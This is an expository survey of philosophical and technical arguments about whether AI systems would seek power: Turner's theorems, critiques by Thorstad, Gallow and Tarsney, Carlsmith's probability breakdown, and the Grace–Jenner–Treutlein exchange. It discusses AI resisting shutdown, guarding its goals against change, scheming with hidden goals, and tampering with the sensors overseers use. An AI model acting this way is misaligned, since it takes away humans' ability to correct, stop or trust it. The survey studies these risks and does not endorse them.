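Even an AI that pursues its goals with perfect consistency will seek power only if those goals make power worth having. Bostrom thought a wide range of goals would, but his work, Arbital and the 2016 model of an agent taking resources did not include a count of them. Alexander Turner, then writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning (training by reward), tried to prove that most goals favor power.

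He had to weaken an early version of the claim. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he conceded that one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out the mature theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), whose final version appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Rohin Shah, who had described the twitching robot, was a co-author.

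### A definition of power

The agent in this theory acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

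Let *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) be the highest expected total that an agent with reward function *R* can earn from state *s* onward. The power of the state is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward of the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. In words, a state gives an agent power if an agent starting there could do well by many different goals.

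Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then choose a workshop, a library or a garden to stay in forever. Each of these four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so shutdown has a power of 1/2, and the state in which the agent can still choose a place has a power of 3/4.

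The definition gives odd results in some cases. By this definition you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that counts only the best policy the agent knows about. Under this variant, an agent with five end states and no idea how to reach any of them in particular has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 if it learns to reach three of them, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.

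The more powerful option is also not always the one that most goals favor. Suppose there are two roads and three end states. The first road keeps all three within reach, but the second leads more directly to two of them. The first road offers more power (3/4 versus 2/3), yet two thirds of goals favor the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar case to show that their main result is not true by definition.

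### Swapping the rewards

An agent that cares about its long-run average reward can ignore the one step it spends choosing a room. It will stay on unless shutdown has the highest of the four rewards. Since each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will stay on under 3/4 of goals.

Turner and colleagues' proof doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. If a goal ranks shutdown first, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the library produces a goal that favors staying on. Swaps with the workshop and the garden do the same, so every goal that favors shutdown has three counterparts that favor staying on. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 favor shutdown and 18 favor staying on.

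Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a goal its orbit. When they write that "most" goals favor one option over another, they mean that in every orbit at least as many goals favor the first as favor the second. They prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another after some relabeling of states, most goals favor ending up in the larger set, provided the outcomes don't overlap in certain ways. An agent can never leave shutdown, so shutdown counts as one outcome, and staying on usually leads to many more. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghost that is about to kill the player, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

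The result is most useful for choices that an agent can't undo. If the agent can step back and choose again, neither action rules out any options. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the match between the two sets. The theorem concerns where agents end up, so a robot can still pause in the middle of a room, but for most goals it won't stay there forever.

Now let training make 90 percent of goals rank shutdown first, and draw the other 10 percent as before. The share that favors staying on falls to

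0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent.

The theorem is still true. The new distribution of goals has four rearrangements, one for each end state that training could have favored. If training had favored the workshop, the library or the garden instead, 97.5 percent of goals would favor staying on. Three of the four rearrangements therefore favor staying on, which is all the theorem requires. But if developers have produced the fourth, the other three are no evidence of what their AI will do.

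The number of end states each action can lead to depends only on the environment. The share of AIs that take the action also depends on how their goals arose, which the theorem leaves out. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if we know nothing else, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power, but that we do know designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find the reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about engineering may be true, but counting rearrangements doesn't support it.

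### Agents that do not optimize

Real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any procedure that takes a setting as input and produces a choice. The setting could be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or just a number.

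A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the setting can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If *n* rearrangements each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the three-room example, this guarantees a ratio of at least three to one in favor of staying on, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only a ratio of at least one to one.

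Even a simple procedure can qualify. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the setting is 1 and toward some fruit if it is from 2 to 6. A procedure that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost does not qualify, because changing the setting doesn't change what it does.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the character can begin by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. If a procedure picks the first move with the highest reward, the ways of assigning rewards that lead to one of the other four moves outnumber those that lead to "down" by at least four to one. If the character will die unless it goes down, most ways of assigning rewards to first moves therefore lead to death, while most ways of assigning rewards to final outcomes lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli note this difference and consider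 procedures that choose by final outcome both more useful and more worrying. The game and the character's options are the same in both cases, so whether "most" rewards favor survival depends on whether they are assigned to first moves or to final outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so developers could not make it leave by placing rewards outside that room. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much more of the game and can learn to pursue whatever developers reward there. By the same reasoning, an AI able to resist shutdown could be trained toward many more outcomes than one that could not, and they predict that most reward functions would then produce agents that seek power.

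This is plausible, since people want AI they can direct to many different tasks. But the ability to retarget a system also gives its developers more control. Most possible phone numbers belong to strangers, yet people usually reach the person they are calling because they don't dial at random. To turn the theorem into a prediction, we would need to know how often developers who aim for a safe setting miss it, and which settings they get instead.

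### Turner's later view

Turner came to doubt that we can learn much about trained systems from his theorems. Both papers start with a reward function and derive what an agent will do as a result. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli already warn against assuming that a trained agent will want the reward, or whatever the reward function scores highly. Rewards change a neural network during training, they write, but don't ensure that the trained network will try to get high reward in new situations.

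He later went much further and called both papers irrelevant counting arguments. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he had thought of reinforcement learning as a way to build reward maximizers. In his revised view, reward mostly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. He applied the same doubts to counting arguments for scheming.

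The proofs are still valid, but Turner gave up the inference from "most reward functions have this optimal policy" to "training will probably produce an AI that behaves this way". The retargetability result might still apply if different rewards reliably gave AIs different internal goals, as Turner and Tadepalli had speculated, but someone would have to show how rewards become goals. Turner remained worried that people would deliberately turn AIs into agents and put them to work on large projects, a concern that doesn't depend on a theorem about randomly chosen goals.

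### From what would help to what an agent will do

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which would apply even if training produced perfect optimizers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
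- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, and the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) repeats that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Shulman's comparison from 2010 already allows for this, since an AI that cares about people will place a lower value on seizing control from them. But the theorems don't show how many AIs will have such scruples.

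In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions even the starting point of Bostrom's argument. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, whether a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco promotes a traveler's goal depends on what the alternative is.

Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorems support the wrong premise of the argument for catastrophe. They mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which helps explain why people could not stop an AI that was already seeking control, but doesn't show that it would seek control in the first place. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad is right about the logic, but resistance to shutdown would be serious even in an AI that didn't seek control, because switching a system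 off is one way to deal with it when it goes wrong.

His best objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying on, and the theorem implies that most goals favor going in. In the example with three rooms, 12/15, or 80 percent, of randomly drawn goals would favor entering a Dreamland with twelve end states.

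A defender could reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, so Dreamland should count as one outcome. But then we can't count states without first deciding which differences an agent will care about, and this is a claim about its goals. Alternatively, a defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then there is a simple way to make them harmless. The first reply seems clearly better, but it gives up the attempt to reach a conclusion without assumptions about goals.

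Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values among these acts would favor one of the last three, but this gives no reason to expect a fairly decent person to harm her. He adds that existing AI systems reproduce many human moral judgments. Bostrom would answer that an AI can understand morality without being moved by it. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says it needs an argument.

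He is less convincing when he complains that the theorems treat a superintelligence as a simple reinforcement learner, too foolish to think about reasons for and against what it does. A theorem about which policy scores highest leaves open how the agent finds that policy, so the agent's thinking could be as sophisticated as we like. The theorems' important simplification is in the agent's goals.

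### Random desires and three biases

Other philosophers have tried to work out what an agent with random goals would do, without relying on Turner's framework. Gallow, who posted a draft of *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) on LessWrong for comments, imagines a superintelligence called Sia that always acts rationally. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful for Sia to have from what would be rational for her to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance he would fail.

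Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving a number to each complete way the world could be. He draws these numbers at random, each independently of the others and with the same expected value. He then proves that in any single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one act is to seize a power plant and the other is to leave it alone.

With three or more options, or a series of choices, he does find some biases.

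The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the expected utility of an act *A* has standard deviation

σ × √(Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)²),

where *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability that *A* leads to world *W*. For an act with a certain result this is σ. For an act with four equally likely results it is σ/2, because her likes and dislikes partly cancel. The act with the certain result is therefore more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the chances that she chooses each of them are 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that with *n* acts, no act has less than a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts.

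The second bias is toward keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires in a way that would make her choose *a*. If she changes them, she gets one particular world, and if she keeps them, she gets whichever of two others she likes better. If how much she likes each of the three worlds is drawn independently from the same distribution, she has a 2/3 chance of preferring to keep her desires.

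The third bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is offered each day, and the game ends once Sia takes one. With four prizes, she takes the first only if she likes it better than the other three, so she waits with a probability of 3/4. This is the same calculation as in the example with shutdown and three rooms. Gallow agrees with Turner about the arithmetic, but he denies that this tendency to wait amounts to a bias toward survival or power.

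To show the difference, he describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Since only roulette leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably play. The example proves that a bias toward more choices can work against survival. But it only works because the safe option ends the game. In ordinary life, death is what ends an agent's choices, so a bias toward later choices will usually favor survival.

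Gallow finds no general bias toward gathering resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion. His conclusion seems too strong, because the result depends heavily on his assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. An agent that wants paperclips will prefer nearly every world with many paperclips to nearly every world with few, however the paperclips came about. Goals with this structure make resources useful. Sia's desires usually lack it, so she is as likely to dislike a world because she has more energy in it as to like it for that reason. Her desires resemble those of Shah's twitching robot more than any goal a developer would recognize. But if real goals have a structure, someone has to study it, and Gallow himself recommends more empirical work on what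 AI systems will want.

### When power is worth having for almost any goal

Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and offers a partial one.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts the arguments that advanced AI must do so. He compares situations by the lotteries over outcomes they offer. In the simplest sense, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose it. In a stronger sense, a situation gives more power if it expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Practically every agent will then choose it, except one that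 is indifferent between all outcomes.

These results cover some of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing. A living agent can also do nothing, so it has at least as much power. Free information also leaves an agent with at least as much power, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Gallow had objected that such claims are trivial. If having power costs nothing then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will accept some risk to gain power. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6, a more powerful position at 0.8 and a disaster at 0. It will gamble on reaching the better position if the chance of disaster, *p*, satisfies

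(1 − *p*) × 0.8 > 0.6,

that is, if *p* is below 25 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't say how large a risk a typical agent would take.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent happy with every outcome except one does better with the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent happy with only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which option is more powerful depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, so, as in the shutdown example,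 we need to know something about how their goals are distributed.

The limitation matters less for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would find this tempting unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a lot to try. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world with many strong rivals. This supports Bostrom's focus on an AI without serious rivals.

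Tarsney leaves open how many agents would seek power when they might fail, but a simple case is easy to work out. An agent can leave things as they are, or try to gain control over three other outcomes, with a probability *q* of success and a utility of 0 if it fails. Draw the utilities of all four outcomes independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. The best of the other three averages 3/4, so the share of goals that favor the attempt is

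*q* × 3/4.

The share is the familiar 75 percent if success is certain, and 15 percent if the chance of success is one in five. More outcomes to choose from would raise the share, but never above *q*. Agents that are hard to please would accept worse odds, because they would see little value in leaving things as they are.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so polite that they would accept any topping another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, which would presumably be true of humans and a misaligned AI.

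He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he allows that AIs might predictably have values that make them avoid power or use it well. But he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a fair reply to critics who stress that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". It doesn't help establish the 50 percent figure, which would have to come from evidence about the goals of real systems.

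### Does an agent have reason to keep its goals?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer makes paperclips until noon, then stops wanting them and makes no more. It never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time. It may have had good reason to keep the goal, but Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish being rational about means from being rational about which ends to have, and instrumental convergence is supposed to follow from rationality about means alone.

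The argument works well for a goal that fades on its own. It is weaker if the agent chooses whether to change its goal, like Gandhi deciding whether to take the pill. A minute before noon, the machine still wants paperclips, so it will refuse the change if it maximizes expected utility. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly had expected utility maximizers in mind.

One could reply that instrumental rationality in the ordinary sense requires less than this. A person who gives up learning the piano has not made a mistake about how to learn it. An AI might give up its goals just as easily, depending on how it was built and trained. But an AI that could drop its goals without being irrational could also keep them and resist people who tried to change them.

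## 2018 to 2022: the case rebuilt premise by premise

The theorems about power couldn't establish which goals real AI systems will have, or how much warning people will get before they become dangerous. Between 2018 and 2022, four writers re-examined the whole argument for catastrophe to find out which premises it depends on. All four took the danger seriously, and each stated premises that the older texts had left implicit.

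### Garfinkel on sudden jumps and separate goals

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became interested in AI safety through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2018 he thought the published case for AI risk was too thin for the number of people changing careers because of it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he pointed out that the case consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of it predated the recent rise of deep learning, and hardly anyone had answered it point by point. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* suggests that machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun dismissed the arguments without a detailed reply because they found them obviously wrong.

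In the standard story, as Garfinkel summarized it, a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than any person or any other machine. Its makers then give it a goal that turns out to be too simple, and the AI pursues it in ways they never intended and can't stop. Garfinkel saw little support for the sudden jump and thought the story had the order of events backwards. In machine learning, developers usually start with a goal or some source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. He also doubted that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. People had already trained machines to recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exact rules for either.

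He developed these doubts in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). In what he calls the "brain in a box" scenario, AI stays narrow and fairly unimportant for years. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one machine becomes able to think about as well as a human in nearly every respect. According to Garfinkel, *Superintelligence* contains no direct argument that this is more likely than smooth progress, in which AI takes over more and more tasks and individual systems slowly become more general. Under smooth progress, by the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most things far better, and many other powerful systems also exist.

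If progress were smooth, developers would see small failures before large ones and could use some AIs to check others. Garfinkel doesn't claim that a warning is enough. People have known about climate change for decades without dealing with it properly, but they are still better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

He accepts the orthogonality thesis, but not the idea that safety researchers face a deadline to learn how to choose an AI's goals before somebody else makes it superintelligent. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust may throw out dusty valuables and rip open the sofa cushions. Nobody would want it, so the company making it has to teach it roughly what people care about before it has a product. Slow progress on goals therefore delays useful machines, and neither can get far ahead of the other.

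Garfinkel admits that this works less well for a task like planning a city. An AI might plan well enough for a city to use it and still be wrong in ways that nobody notices for years. The protection is strongest where people can quickly judge the results, and the same condition limited Karnofsky's case for tools.

Garfinkel's remaining objection, to instrumental convergence, is that even if most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to do terrible things, it doesn't follow that engineers will probably build such an AI. If an airplane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations has them all closed, yet airplanes fly with their windows closed. Turner later criticized his own theorems for a similar reason.

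One reply is that training could produce an AI that has a hidden goal of its own and behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. Carlsmith later examined this possibility as "scheming". Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that with gradual progress, people should see clumsy attempts at deception first. Children, for example, lie often and badly, and a robot hand had already learned to look as if it was gripping an object when it wasn't. If 100 AIs each had a 90 percent chance of getting away with a lie, the chance that all of them succeed would be 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or less than 1 in 30,000. But this assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and copies of one model may all get away with the same lie.

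In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said he felt something had gone wrong in how the community came to accept the classic arguments, though he wasn't sure what. He thought Christiano's influential 2018 post against a sudden takeoff could have appeared in the mid-2000s. In his talk he had also warned against "justification drift", where people stay just as worried while their reasons change. The restatements that followed do change the reasons. One reader replied that the old arguments had been overextended rather than wrong, and that the new ones add premises to them. This defense is reasonable if the added premises have their own support.

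### Ngo's second species

*AGI safety from first principles* starts by comparing humans with other animals. Humans control the world more than any other animal does because our intelligence lets us coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If we build AIs that are better at these things and don't want to obey us, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a single dominant machine.

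Ngo also tries to say what an agent is without relying on utility functions, whose use in this debate he had already criticized. He treats agency as a matter of degree and breaks it into six traits:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
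- Scale: it takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

An ordinary chess program makes plans and judges them by their outcomes, but it has no self-awareness and its plans cover only the game. Most people have every trait to some degree, but are rather poor at coherence.

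Ngo keeps Bostrom's list of instrumental goals but applies it to fewer agents. He argues that an AI will seek dangerous amounts of influence only if its final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from that influence, and only if it pursues the instrumental goals even when they lead to extremes. He doesn't assume that AIs will meet both conditions, but he expects that goals learned on small tasks will sometimes "generalise to be larger in scope". He also distinguishes the objective that designers write down from the goals the AI ends up with, whereas the story of the careless paperclip instruction treats them as the same.

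In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists three ways AIs might gain power. They might seek it as a means to other goals, want it for its own sake, or receive it from people without seeking it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns only the first. An AI with bad goals could do great harm if people put it in charge of companies and armies, even if it never sought power, so an objection to the thesis doesn't remove this risk.

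Treating agency as a matter of degree makes the argument more realistic but harder to complete. Ngo doesn't say how much of each trait an AI would need to be dangerous, so we can't conclude that training will produce a dangerous amount of agency just because it encourages agency.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that each premise of the argument would be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The report concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; they make and carry out plans based on models of the world; and those models are accurate enough to represent what the systems could gain by having power over people.

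| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
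| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Neither thesis appears among the premises, but Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence in arguing for the third, which compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. This comparison improves on the claim that an AI's goals will "differ from ours", because a small difference might do no harm and because people can choose not to deploy a system that looks dangerous. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems, so it doesn't require a single AI to defeat everyone else.

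Multiplying so many premises risks what Yudkowsky had earlier named the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which implied about a 2 percent chance overall, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argued that people who reason this way tend to forget that each success makes the next more likely, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and overlook other routes to the same result.

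Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so his multiplication is valid. But it is hard to imagine accurately a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, because such a disaster would be evidence that safeguards work badly and would also frighten people into improving them. The result is sensitive to such judgments. If we raise only the two 40 percent figures to 60, the total becomes 12 percent. If we treat the first two premises as certain, because people are clearly building such systems, his other figures give about 10 percent.

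Splitting the good outcome into many required steps can also bias the risk estimate upward. If survival required six things to go right and each had a 65 percent chance, humanity would have less than an 8 percent chance of surviving. The breakdown is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree. The final figure covers only one route to catastrophe before 2070, so it is not an estimate of all the risk from AI.

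### Grace's three claims

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the most thorough list of gaps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Her version of the argument has three parts:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are useful, because training may produce them by accident, and because coherence may strengthen whatever goals they have.
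2. If so, the outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, because good goals are hard to find and hard to instill.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control from humans, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She says some of the gaps can probably be filled, and for each gap she describes what the world might look like if that gap matters. She concludes that worrying about AI is reasonable, but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. One commenter suggested listing the obstacles to each of her happier scenarios, and thought the list might make catastrophe look overwhelmingly likely.

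Seven weeks later, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her point by point. They defend the claim that without big advances in alignment, AI development would probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually. They also redefine the argument's main term. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some could disempower humanity, rather than asking what a slightly superhuman AI could do. Several of Grace's objections then no longer apply. But their claim is also weaker, since it leaves open whether the advances in alignment will come in time.

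### How goal-directed would an AI have to be?

Grace suspects that "goal-directed" changes meaning during the argument. A utility maximizer has some reason to control anything that affects its goal. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they may still fight over the energy needed to make them. But economic pressure favors only systems that get useful things done, and these might be much less single-minded.

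Grace calls a machine a pseudo-agent if it pushes toward some goal without being a utility maximizer. Every real agent is one, because perfect maximization takes too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat, near the weak end, to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, paying for research and building a mining empire. She thinks many useful machines could be near the weak end. A household robot, for example, might run on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy reliably without searching for strange new ways to tidy or trying to make itself more consistent.

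Customers have a reason to want more than this, since a goal-directed system saves them the work of deciding how to reach an objective. But if maximizers are as hard to control as the argument for catastrophe assumes, customers also have a reason to want something well short of one. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Grace expects that, because some of the harm falls on others, the market will settle on more agency than would be best for society, but not an extreme amount. The pull toward coherence she had described in 2021 might not turn such a system into a maximizer either, because some attempts to fix inconsistencies leave a system as inconsistent as before.

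Jenner and Treutlein reply that utility maximization is not needed. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably makes some objective come about, and they think the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. An AI can drive a car across town without doing anything alarming, but nobody knows how to prevent all diseases. An AI that could do that would have to find methods no human has found, and they expect most of those methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. For example, once one party uses AI to place its election advertising, the other party has to beat an opponent that has AI.

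They agree that people won't knowingly deploy a system that leads to disaster. But people might not notice that things are getting worse, or their safety methods might work until the system reaches some level of ability and then fail suddenly.

This is a good answer to the example of the tidying robot, which could never cure a new disease. The claim about "most" routes is weaker, because it has the same form as the argument about airplane windows. Proving an unsolved theorem requires finding a new route to a difficult objective, but it need not involve power over anyone. The claim is more convincing when the objective itself consists of overcoming other people, as in Jenner and Treutlein's main example of preventing anyone else from ever building an AI that destroys the world. They concede that their view of how dangerous such a plan would be rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

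A commenter on Grace's essay argued that even if most AIs are modest, the more groups build them, the more likely it is that one will want to control everything. The modest AIs would then have to be good enough at long-term planning to stop it, but they might be safe because they don't plan long-term.

### Are small errors in values fatal?

People disagree about values, and even one person might reach different conclusions after long reflection, depending on how the reflection went. Grace argues that a future controlled by an AI whose values fall within this range of human variation need not be worse than one controlled by other humans. Incentives can also keep a wider range of values in check, since most nasty people behave tolerably most of the time. She expects this second range to be narrower for very capable AIs. We therefore need to know how large the errors in alignment will be and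 how large they can safely get, not just that alignment will be imperfect.

Katja Grace thinks the differences between AI and human values might be small. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that lacks boredom, which Grace compares to a face without a nose. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a trained image generator almost never does. Someone listing values by hand could leave one out entirely, but machines now learn from examples.

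Jenner and Treutlein accept part of this. If the AI's utility function is only slightly wrong about every outcome, little is lost, much as a small irrelevant extra did little harm in *On the fragility of values*. They worry instead about a function that is nearly perfect in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. An AI that learned its values from human approval may give this outcome a high score.

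A function can fail in this way even if its average error is tiny. Suppose it scores all but one of a million outcomes correctly. The best outcome is worth 100, and the exception is worth nothing but scores 1,000. The average error is only 0.001, yet an AI that searches all million outcomes for the highest score will choose the worthless one.

Commenters argued at length about the comparison with faces. Critics of Grace pointed out that an image generator imitates typical faces, whereas a powerful AI would look for the outcome that scores best, and the picture that a face detector scores highest is not a human face. Others answered that nobody uses these models that way, and that a generator's most likely output looks normal. But the most likely essay is not a very good one, so an AI has to aim beyond its examples to do better than them. Another commenter doubted that agents try to maximize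 their own internal scores. People want friends, for example, but they don't look for whatever would most strongly activate the part of the brain that recognizes a friend.

Who is right depends on how the AI uses what it has learned. If it searches very hard for the highest-scoring future, rare errors matter enormously. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts this but argues that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would be safe to optimize extremely hard. Even with less extreme search, more training data won't remove errors made by the people who supply it. Another commenter observed that humans are excellent at judging whether something is a face but much worse at judging whether a complicated plan is good.

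Grace adds that goals must reach far into the future to make taking over the universe worthwhile. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game, for example, shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to play better chess later. Jenner and Treutlein answer that if an AI could take over the world within a year, goals that extend only a few years would be enough. This is true, but it makes this part of the argument depend on how quickly and easily an AI could take over.

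### Where human power comes from

Grace thinks the comparison with other species misidentifies the source of human power. The comparison suggests that humans rule because they are clever, so something cleverer would rule instead. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary American of today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob relies on the intelligence of millions of other people, through their accumulated discoveries and the markets and communications that coordinate their work. A single human-level mind on its own may produce "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

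An AI somewhat smarter than any person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. Intelligence also brings only moderate advantages among humans. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than average.

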